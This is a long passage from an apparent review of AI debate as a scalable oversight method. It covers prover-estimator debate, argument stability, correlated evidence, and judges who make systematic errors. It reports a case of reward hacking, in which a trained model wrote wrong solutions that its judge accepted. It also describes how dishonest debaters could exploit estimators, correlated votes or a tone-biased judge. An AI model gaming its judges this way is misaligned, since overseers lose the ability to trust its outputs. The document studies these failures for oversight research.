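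The argument fails if the real ρ is higher than the one used to set the rewards. Suppose the rewards assume ρ = 4, but the prover's true claim depends on ten subclaims that must all hold, each of which depends on ten more. The estimator first gives the claim a probability of 0%, which saves it 1/64, or about 0.016. It then spreads its doubt evenly, with an error of 1/10 on each subclaim and 1/100 on each of the smaller ones, and loses only 0.01 when the human answers, which is less than it saved by lying. Setting ρ to 10 fixes this, but lowers the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to 1/10^(d+1), which is one in ten million for a debate of six rounds.

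Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare prover-estimator debate with a plain recursive debate in which B picks subclaims at random. With q subclaims per round and d rounds, B finds a single hidden flaw in one plain recursive debate out of q^d, which is one in a million for ten subclaims and six rounds. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates for a useful training signal, or about 4,000 for six rounds if ρ is 4.

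### Ten ranges and one hidden factor

When the dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime, the estimator assigns the claim a probability of zero, because the fast test has ruled it out. The prover then presents its ten ranges, and the estimator says that exactly one contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with the estimator's initial probability of zero, so the prover gains nothing in the first round.

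The prover then picks a range. Nine times out of ten it contains no factor, so the estimator's 10% estimate is off by 1/10. When the prover splits this range into ten smaller ones, the estimator gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor, which adds up to 10% and makes the estimates consistent again. The error on the next range the prover picks will almost always be 1/100. Narrowing the search for a factor of RSA-2048 to a single number would take about 300 rounds, and the error would keep shrinking by a factor of ten each round.

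The average payoff is zero even before these errors shrink. Suppose the debate stops after two rounds and the prover has said that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the prover is right and gains 0.01. In the remaining case, the range contains the factor and the prover loses 0.99, which cancels the gains. The gains and losses also cancel if the prover says "too high". The estimator never finds the factor and doesn't need to, as long as the prover can't tell where the probabilities are wrong.

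### Probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth

In a real debate, the uncertainty will rarely be spread so evenly, and the prover may have partial knowledge to exploit. The soundness proof therefore uses a more general idea from computer science. Dwork, Kim and colleagues asked in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) what it means for a computer program to assign one patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, when that patient will either survive or not.

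They imagine a medical board that audits the program. The board receives patient files, each with an outcome attached. In one set of files, the outcomes are what really happened. In the other, a random draw produced each outcome from the program's own probability for that patient. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if no test available to the board can tell the two sets apart. Formally, for every test D in a chosen class,

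|P[D accepts a file with the real outcome] − P[D accepts a file with the drawn outcome]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no feasible examination can tell which is which. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival still passes the audit. If one of the available tests can identify some of the survivors, the program has to give them a higher probability to pass. When the board can also see the program's predictions, passing the audit is equivalent to being calibrated both overall and within many groups of patients, which Dwork and colleagues call multi-calibration.

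They also show that the size of a program that can pass such an audit depends on how complex the tests are and how small ε is, but not on how complex the process behind the real outcomes is. Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar result, with questions and subclaims in place of patients and correct answers in place of outcomes. The tests are small calculations that use the prover's strategy. An estimator can therefore match a prover of limited ability even when neither of them can find the correct answers.

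This limits the prover's payoff in each round. The prover's reward depends on a pattern of answers drawn from the estimator's distribution. Calculating this reward is itself one of the tests, so replacing the drawn pattern with the correct answers changes the average reward by less than some small number δ. With the correct answers, the reward depends only on whether the prover can guess the direction of the estimator's error in the previous round. That guess is another test, so the prover earns less than δ from it on average. The prover therefore earns less than 2δ per round on average, and setting δ = η/(2d + 1) gives the theorem's margin η. The prover also receives an opening reward, worth 1/ρ^(d+1) when its answer is correct. On average, the prover can't do noticeably better on this reward against the estimator's probability than against the truth.

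### An estimator that exists but that nobody can compute

The proof constructs the estimator by online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting a set of numbers in small steps as errors are found. The method starts by giving all 2^q patterns of answers equal probability on every question. It then looks for a test whose average result on the correct answers differs by δ or more from its average on answers drawn from the current probabilities. If it finds one, it shifts some probability towards the patterns that would reduce the difference, adjusts the probabilities so that they again form a valid distribution, and looks for another test.

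By a known bound, this method stops after at most 9 × 2^q/δ² steps. With two subclaims and δ = 0.1, the limit is 3,600 steps. Each step makes the final estimator slightly larger, because it must apply the same series of adjustments to every new question.

Nobody can carry out this construction, because each step compares the estimator's answers with the correct ones, and finding those would take exponential computing power. But the finished estimator doesn't need the correct answers, because it consists of a fixed list of tests and adjustments that can be applied to a new question by consulting the prover. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find one that performs as well.

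The size limit also grows quickly. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^18 for 20, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. The margin η also has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or it hides the difference between honest and dishonest provers. With ρ = 4, five rounds and η at a tenth of the honest payoff, 1/η² adds another factor of about 1.7 billion. These are upper limits from a proof. A real estimator might need far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

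### What the guarantee leaves open

Soundness holds against a prover whose strategy is already fixed. The matching idea in game theory is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other gives its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that near such an equilibrium, with the prover as the leader, the share of questions the prover gets wrong is at most

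2ε + (η + 2α) ρ^(d+1).

Here α is how far the players are from an exact equilibrium, measured in payoff, and 2ε allows for questions on which the prover has no stable argument that it fully understands. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, α has to be below about 2.4 millionths to keep its contribution under two percentage points, even though the payoff from a single debate can be close to 1. The estimator also has to stay close to its best reply as the prover changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each prover update. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a small language model in roughly this way, and the debates failed to elicit truthful reasoning.

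The guarantee is also an average over a particular mix of questions. If the formula allows errors on 5% of them, all the errors could fall on one subject, and we couldn't tell from the theorem which one. An estimator that works for one mix may also not work for another.

Li and colleagues removed both limitations in October 2026. In their protocol, B first checks how stable A's argument is and wins at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise B draws a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion. If A's claim is false, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim that A answered wrongly. A false answer therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d on every question, and an honest A with a stable argument always wins. B needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't have to estimate whether any subclaim is true.

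Li and colleagues prove that the remaining factor of ρ^d is unavoidable. Suppose an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, and every final claim requires a different question to the human oracle. Any checker that is right 90% of the time must then consult the oracle at least 0.8 × ρ^d times, even with an honest debater's help. This count includes B's own predictions of human answers. The bound applies as long as asking questions is the only way to learn about human judgment.

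### When the prover knows more than the estimator

The prover and estimator also need similar knowledge. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the RSA-2048 debate, a prover that secretly knew the factors could claim that the number is prime and then steer the debate to the range that contains one. After two rounds, the estimator would still give a 99% chance that this range contains no factor. The prover would say "too high", the human would confirm it, and the prover would score 0.99 even though its main answer was false. An honest prover is guaranteed only 1/64 if ρ is 4.

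Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, for example two copies of one model. He described the necessary condition as "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B is the estimator. He thinks a prover shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar model that can see its reasoning or its context. In the proof, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy, so it could find out which range the prover is heading for. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

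Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider it unrealistic to assume two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They construct proofs that need only one prover, whose claims the verifier spot-checks. Their method is restricted to cases where the conclusion would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or where the oracle has a special algebraic structure, which is hard to imagine for human judgment. The first condition is a form of stability, so removing the second debater doesn't make fragile arguments easier to check.

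### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics. But in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original description of the problem. She thought the result shouldn't much change anyone's opinion of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

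Her point concerns honest arguments that are long and fragile, which the 2020 work sought to distinguish from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate stops obfuscated arguments from earning a reward by limiting the reward for all fragile arguments. An honest prover who can defend the fast test only with a long chain of lemmas is therefore in the same position as the prover with ten subclaims that must all hold. Barnes had never doubted that a protocol could be sound if it ignored every argument that might be obfuscated.

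She was commenting on the 2025 version, which required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. That excluded any argument in which errors add up. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so it admits such arguments in principle, but the honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks by the same factor each time. The correction therefore makes little practical difference for a long chain of lemmas.

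Irving agreed with her assessment. He and Brown-Cohen write in their post that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, was less convinced. He asked whether Barnes already knew that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. He thought most people familiar with the problem didn't know this and should update significantly on the new result. He also asked whether her objection was that the small estimators in the proof were too theoretical to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem.

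She sees two ways forward. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a lemma is sound, but they can't see which range contains a factor. A protocol that distinguished these cases could accept the long proof and reject the list of ranges.

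Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue over whether the proof uses another theorem, Y. The judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like.

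## Which arguments survive small errors in probability

An honest prover's guaranteed reward depends on ρ, the factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow when they combine into a conclusion. For many arguments, counting is enough to find ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug whose trials are two-thirds favourable, for which ρ is 4. Suppose 20 of 30 trials are favourable, and the conclusion is that most trials favour the drug. To deny this, a dishonest estimator must be wrong about at least five of the favourable trials, which brings their number down to 15. It can do this with only a small error on each trial by stating a joint distribution in which there is a 20% chance that five of the 20, picked at random, are unfavourable, and otherwise all 20 are favourable. Each favourable trial is then wrong with probability 20% × 5/20 = 5%, but the conclusion is wrong 20%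 of the time, four times as often.

No other distribution does more damage. If each of the 20 answers is wrong at most 5% of the time, there is on average at most one wrong answer. Overturning the conclusion takes five, so it can happen at most one time in five. The same reasoning works whenever the subclaims count equally and the correct conclusion is yes:

ρ = (number of true subclaims) / (number of them that must be wrong to overturn the conclusion).

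Scientists who pool studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention this practice as a familiar test of stability, but it is a weaker test than calculating ρ. Dropping any one of the 30 trials leaves a clear majority in favour of the drug, yet ρ is still 4 because it allows for errors in several trials at once.

### Nine subclaims under different rules

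The table applies the formula to arguments with nine subclaims. The last column gives the honest prover's guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), for a four-round debate in which every split has the same ρ.

| Rule | True subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must hold | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1/59,049 |
| Most must hold | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1/243 |
| Most must hold | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | about 1/19 |

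Six out of nine is also two-thirds, but here ρ is 3 rather than 4 because nine subclaims cannot tie exactly, so the estimator has to go slightly further to overturn the majority.

Four rounds of splitting into nine produce 9^4 = 6,561 final claims. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates for a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. That is about 10 debates if ρ is 1.8 and 81 if ρ is 3. If every subclaim has to hold, ρ is 9 and the method needs 6,561 debates, which is no better than a plain recursive debate in which B picks subclaims at random. Dividing the argument differently, such as into three over eight rounds, doesn't help, because 3^8 is also 6,561.

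Showing that such an argument fails is much easier. If one of nine required steps is false, the correct conclusion is no, and the estimator can overturn it only by being wrong about that step. Here ρ is 1. A stable argument is therefore available to a prover that knows which step of a proof is false, but not to one defending a correct proof of the same length.

The protocol uses a single ρ for the whole debate. If an argument pools evidence at three levels but depends on nine things all holding at the fourth, the rewards have to be set for ρ = 9 at every level.

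### Fractional block sensitivity

The values in the ρ column are what computer scientists call fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a group of answers that changes the result if all of them are reversed. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks, no two of which share an answer. When all nine subclaims are true and the majority decides, a sensitive block needs at least five members, so there is room for only one.

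The fractional version allows overlapping groups. Each group gets a weight, and the weights of all the groups that contain a given answer must add up to at most 1. There are 126 ways to choose five answers out of nine, and each answer belongs to 70 of these groups. If every group gets a weight of 1/70, the total weight of all the groups is 126/70 = 1.8.

A dishonest estimator can also use these weights to choose its errors. It multiplies each group's weight by ε to get the probability that exactly that group of answers is wrong. The limit on the weights keeps each subclaim's error within ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability 1.8ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect stability to fractional block sensitivity in an appendix to the corrected paper.

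*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes a mirror-image problem whose solution shows that the estimator can't do better. The problem is to find the smallest total weight that can be placed on the individual answers, instead of the groups, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. A weight of 1/5 on each of the nine answers is enough, and the total is again 1.8. The two totals are equal for every yes-or-no rule and every set of answers, a result that *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits to Tal (2013).

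The second set of weights is useful for checking an argument at random. If a debater claims that all nine subclaims are true but most are false, then at least five are false, and a random pick finds a false one with probability at least 5/9, or 1/1.8. Li and colleagues' protocol relies on this 1/ρ chance at every split.

### The correction of July 2026

The first version of the paper bounded the estimator's errors in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. The corrected version bounds the errors in marginal probabilities instead.

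An estimator's marginal probabilities can be nearly right while its conditional probabilities are badly wrong. In an invented example, nine subclaims are all true, but the estimator assigns a 95% probability to all nine being true and a 5% probability to all nine being false. Its marginal probability for each subclaim is 95%, which is only five points too low. However, conditional on the first subclaim being false, its probability for the second is 0, when the correct value is 1.

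The 2025 definition of stability considered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly correct, which excludes the estimator in the example. A majority of nine looked extremely stable under that definition, because it is wrong at most about 0.003% of the time if every conditional probability is within five points of the truth. The estimator in the example makes the majority wrong 5% of the time, about 1,500 times as often, without moving any marginal probability by more than five points.

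The correction also changed the possible values of ρ. In 2025, ρ had to be below 1, and the main theorem used 1/2. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that year described a stable argument as one where an estimator that gives each subclaim 90% should give the main claim about 95%. With marginal probabilities, no argument can guarantee this, because the subclaims might all be wrong in the same 10% of cases. If the main claim depends on the subclaims at all, ρ is at least 1.

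### Buying stability with independent evidence

The 2025 paper also contained a method for making fragile arguments stable (Theorem 8.3), which is no longer in the revised version. The method adapted an idea John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines out of unreliable components. Such a machine does each operation several times and uses the majority result.

In a debate, this means replacing each question to the human judge with several questions about separate pieces of evidence, then taking the majority answer. For example, if an argument depends on whether a drug trial was properly randomized, the verifier might ask what the allocation records show, what an outside auditor found, and whether the two groups of patients were similar at the start.

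The theorem required each piece of evidence to give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), where n is the length of the question, whatever the other pieces showed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted that a probability of 2/3 would also be enough with more votes. The construction repeated the voting at every level of the argument, with new evidence each time. With nine votes at each of four levels, every original question needs 9^4 = 6,561 independent pieces of evidence.

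How much the votes help depends on how their errors coincide. Suppose there are nine votes and each is wrong 5% of the time:

- If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.003% of the time, or once in 30,000.
- If all nine fail together, it is wrong 5% of the time, so eight of the votes add nothing.
- In the worst arrangement, five votes picked at random are wrong 9% of the time, and the rest of the time all nine are right. Each vote is still wrong only 5% of the time, but the majority is wrong 9% of the time and would be less reliable than a single vote.

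The 9% is ρε, with ρ = 1.8 and ε = 5%. The corrected definition of stability limits only the marginal errors, so it has to allow for this arrangement.

By the corrected definition, voting can make an argument less stable. Suppose an argument requires nine claims to hold, and nine votes decide each claim. The estimator can pick one claim at random and doubt five of its votes. Each claim adds 1.8 to the total, so ρ is 9 × 1.8 = 16.2, compared with 9 without voting. The old construction doesn't ensure stability under the corrected definition, even when the real evidence is independent, because the estimator's doubts can still be correlated.

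Relying on votes also creates a safety problem. If pieces of evidence share a flaw, the majority can be wrong, and the protocol then rewards the prover for defending a false answer, whereas fragility alone doesn't help a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and pointed out that asking the human oracle more questions can't show that pieces of evidence are independent. That requires some other knowledge of where the evidence came from. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent.

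### What correlation does to a vote

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, considers how a dishonest prover could exploit this gap. The prover might supply many pieces of evidence that rest on one hidden assumption, so they all fail if it fails. Checking the pieces one at a time would reveal nothing unusual, because each is wrong as rarely as the theorem requires.

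The underlying problem is well known in the study of voting. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, says that if voters are each right more often than not and make their errors independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* explains that the theorem fails without independence, and that the majority may be no more accurate than one voter, however many people vote.

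The post also calculates that a correlation of just 0.01 between votes limits any number of them to the value of 100 independent ones. Established work supports this figure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of votes and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. With φ = 0.01, 100 votes are worth about 50 independent ones and 1,000 votes are worth about 91. The number approaches 1/φ = 100 but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already studied the problem for numerical estimates, and they found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

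The limit of 100 applies to how precisely the votes measure a share, such as the percentage who say yes, and doesn't directly give the chance that the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* shows that, with very many votes, this chance equals the probability that some shared cause makes the typical voter wrong more than half the time. If shared causes make voters less accurate but still right more than half the time, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right.

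For votes that are each wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 is therefore compatible with several outcomes, even if the number of votes is unlimited:

- If shared causes shift every voter's error rate between about 3% and 7%, the majority is almost never wrong.
- If all the votes simply copy one vote in 1% of cases and are independent otherwise, the majority is wrong 0.05% of the time.
- In the worst case, it is wrong about 0.23% of the time.

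The last figure comes from a standard inequality that the forum post applies:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.45²) ≈ 0.0023.

It is about 70 times the error rate of nine independent votes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski (2010) with the general point that groups of voters with the same pairwise correlations can produce majorities of very different accuracy. Estimating the correlation therefore gives only an upper limit on the risk.

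### How correlated real judges are

Correlations among real judges can be far higher than 0.01. Kohli tested nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, and Kohli estimates that it would have been right on about 94% if the errors had been independent.

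Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence, since all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same company. A judge who assumed that models from different companies make independent errors would have trusted the panel far too much.

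People did better, and Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of such questions. Their errors were still not independent, because some questions mislead many people at once.

Checking pieces of evidence together rather than one at a time can reveal a strong correlation between their errors. Suppose each piece is wrong 5% of the time. Two pieces are both wrong in 5% of cases if they always fail together, but in only 0.25% if they are independent. A hundred past cases with known answers would usually show the difference. With a correlation of 0.01, however, both are wrong in about 0.30% of cases, and distinguishing that from 0.25% takes on the order of 100,000 pairs.

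The forum post suggests auditing a prover's past debates in this way and not relying on votes when the worst-case error is too high. It acknowledges that a patient prover could build up a clean record first.

### Pooled evidence and long proofs

Arguments that draw on a lot of evidence and don't need all of it to hold tend to have a low ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. The prover defends the change with enough tests that the estimator can be unsure what any one test shows and still conclude that the code probably works.

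The margin matters as much as the amount of evidence. Suppose now that each clause in the lease has a fixed answer, and that 90 of the 100 clauses bind the tenant. Six errors are enough to overturn the claim that at least 85 do, so ρ is 90/6 = 15. If exactly 85 clauses bind, one error is enough and ρ is 85. The weaker claim that at least half the clauses bind has a ρ of only about 2.2 when 90 do. An honest prover can often make its case more stable by claiming less, but the weaker claim may not answer the question people wanted to ask.

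Long proofs are at the other extreme. Barnes listed them, along with other conjunctive arguments, among those the 2025 condition ruled out. Under the corrected condition, a proof with 1,000 necessary steps needs on the order of 1,000 debates to give a useful training signal, however the prover groups the steps.

Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness. She thinks the important thing is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest as it moves down through the subclaims. Under the factor ρ^d, an argument with a ρ of 1.8 and ten levels needs around 360 debates, while one with a ρ of 9 and two levels needs 81. A short argument in which every subclaim has to hold can therefore take fewer debates to check than a long one with a lot of redundancy.

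Irving explained why the prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims. Without this requirement, he wrote, one could translate any problem into an algebraic form in which each claim always has a lot of independent evidence. This would make the argument stable in theory, but the prover might be unable to answer the new questions.

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose sending subclaims to the proof checker Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the whole chain of steps becomes one settled subclaim, and the estimator can no longer assign a small chance of error to each step. This would distinguish the honest prover from the dishonest one in the RSA-2048 debate. The honest prover could submit a formal proof that the fast test is reliable, together with a record of the test's result. Because one of the dishonest prover's ranges contains a factor, it couldn't produce a valid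 proof that none of them does.

The proposal requires the prover to write out every step, which recursive debate was meant to avoid. But a program checks those steps, so their number no longer determines how much human effort the debate needs. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. A proof checker also can't settle whether a trial was properly randomized or whether a physical model fits a real iceberg, so small errors can still undermine long arguments that depend on such judgments.

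## A judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

A stable argument can tolerate small doubts about its subclaims, but the debate still depends on the judge answering the final questions correctly. Suppose a court would strike out the lease's repainting clause, but 80% of raters believe it binds the tenant. Asking more raters would not correct the mistake. In the random-answer protocol, a debater who states 80% passes the raters' test, while one who knows the law and states 5% loses as soon as its opponent objects. Training would therefore reward the debaters for repeating the raters' mistake.

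In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers on some subset of questions. They suggested two versions of the problem, one in which the errors fall on a randomly selected subset and one in which they can fall on any subset of limited size. In the second version, as with the correlated votes in the previous section, errors may hit every question in a majority vote at once. This version is closer to how people behave, because judges' biases are highly correlated across people and over time, according to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute.

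### Irving's assumption about the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a protocol for errors that can fall anywhere. He describes the judge as a function

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For the repainting clause, H gives 80% yes and 20% no. This allows for noise, because each answer is a random draw, and for systematic error, because the distribution can favour the wrong answer.

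A debate is a shortcut for a computation that is too expensive to run in full, such as following every branch of an argument and asking people about every final claim. Earlier theory assumes that the full computation would give a safe answer with real human judges. It would then have to ask enough people to average out the noise, and enough different questions to get around systematic mistakes. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask. He starts with a computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, and adds an assumption:

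H is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions the judge gets wrong. If developers know about a particular mistake, they can deal with it separately.

### Letting one debater overwrite the judge

Debater A argues for a claim and B argues against it. B picks a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. Whenever the verifier asks the judge a question from this set, B may replace the judge's answer.

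If A's claim is false, B can pick exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct them. The verifier then receives only correct answers, and A loses. If A's claim is true, B can replace correct answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win if and only if it has an argument that is robust to errors on a share ε of questions. To be safe, A needs an argument that is robust to twice that share, because B can leave the judge's own mistakes in place and add others.

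Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 1%. The judge may be wrong on up to 10 questions, and B may overwrite 10 answers. If A claims that a drug works, A could rely on a single judgment, that the largest trial was sound and favourable, or on the majority of separate judgments about many trials.

| Argument | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Survives 10 overwritten answers? | Also survives 10 mistakes by the judge? |
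|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 1 | No | No |
| 30 trials, 20 favourable | 5 | No | No |
| 30 trials, all favourable | 15 | Yes | No |
| 45 trials, all favourable | 23 | Yes | Yes |

B can defeat the single judgment by changing one answer, even if the drug works and the judge was right. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to guard against unknown mistakes.

The number of questions also matters. If μ covers a million questions equally, 1% of them is 10,000, so B can overwrite all 45 answers about the trials, and no argument of that length can win.

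### Which questions to count

Irving considers two choices for μ: a natural distribution of questions that people normally meet, and the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. A low error rate on the first does not imply a low error rate on the second. If people are wrong about 1% of natural questions, and debaters learn to take 60% of their questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong at least 60% of the time.

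Developers can always learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In either case, they have to assume that the judge's error rate is low.

Training a model against a judge can quickly make the judge less reliable, even when the judge itself does not change. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the average vote set the reward. Averaging reduces noise but not systematic error. When the model trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

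When the same model also played a critic who attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

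*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when people review AI-generated research, optimization pressure concentrates the AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Using a frozen copy of the debater

Even if everyone agrees on μ, B cannot write out its set of questions, because it would have to label every possible question in advance. Irving therefore adapts the idea of questioning a copy of a debater:

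1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of B, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. The verifier draws sample questions from μ and asks the snapshot whether it would reject the judge's answer to each. It resets the snapshot every time and checks that the share of rejections is no higher than ε.
4. A and B hold the debate. If a question reaches the judge and the snapshot rejects it, B may choose the answer.

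Because of the resets, the snapshot can't behave differently once the check is over. The check takes no human time, since nobody has to answer the sample questions. A few thousand questions are enough to distinguish a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate. A can also predict what the snapshot will reject and plan its argument accordingly.

The difficulty is that the snapshot must work out a lot in advance, because it has to choose which of the judge's answers to distrust before receiving A's argument. Irving considered building the set of distrusted answers during the debate, but he didn't know how to divide the allowance among the branches of an argument, because different branches can lead to the same question. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

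Brown-Cohen and colleagues later named protecting against systematic human error as a goal for work beyond prover-estimator debate. A specific version, in which the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias, is on UK AISI's list of open problems.

### Wei Dai's objections

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone could verify ε by experiment. Many of the questions people would want to ask the judge have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's.

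Irving gave two partial answers. A larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with the judge's gives some information about ε. This also requires knowing μ, which he said is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the protocol starts to hold back useful work, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

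Both methods can leave ε too low. The first misses any mistakes that the expert team shares with the judge. The second measures how much protection developers have the resources to provide, which may be less than the judge's error rate requires.

Dai's other objection used the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that can, and measuring its errors over all programs equally. If the debate is about one program, B can overwrite every answer relevant to it, because these answers concern only a tiny fraction of all programs. A can then win only if it can settle the question without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether B gets to choose its set after seeing the main question, which it does in Irving's version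 with the snapshot.

Irving's reply didn't address the analogy. The million-question example has the same problem, as does any argument whose questions together make up less than ε of μ. A could win only if its arguments drew on a large part of everything people might ask, or if developers measured errors over a much narrower set of questions.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skills. Some of these mistakes are mostly random, but manipulation can push people in a predictable direction. A single number ε does not distinguish random mistakes from those caused by manipulation.

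### A judge swayed by tone

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner described a judge who finds any claim probable if its tone is positive and improbable if its tone is negative. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can choose their tone. The estimator could try to predict the judge's answers and give those, but they may contradict one another.

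For example, suppose the main claim is that a drug is safe. The prover can write "patients' livers stayed healthy" or "no patient suffered liver damage". The two statements mean nearly the same thing, but this judge says yes to the first and no to the second.

If the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 50% or less, the prover says "too low" and uses subclaims that support the claim. If the estimator goes above 50%, the prover says "too high" and uses subclaims that count against it. Either way, the estimator's probability is at least 50 points away from the conclusion that the judge's answers support. In the two-round debate with ρ = 4, the estimator then loses at least 1/32, twice the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. The prover can gain this amount whether or not the drug is safe.

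Irving replied that such a bias can make the full computation unsafe before any protocol is chosen. Even asking this judge about every branch of the argument would give a wrong answer. He thought some protocols might still protect against certain kinds of systematic error, and pointed to his overwriting proposal. It wouldn't help much here, because tone affects far more than a small share of questions. But this bias is known, so developers could try to remove it by having someone reword every claim neutrally.

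Irving worried about a similar bias in AI safety research, where people "love to be optimistic" that new safety schemes might work. Many organizations plan to have AI systems do some of this research and have people judge the results through methods such as debate.

### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They assume "good human input", which means human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions the judge actually receives. By this wording, the relevant error rate is the one on this induced distribution of questions.

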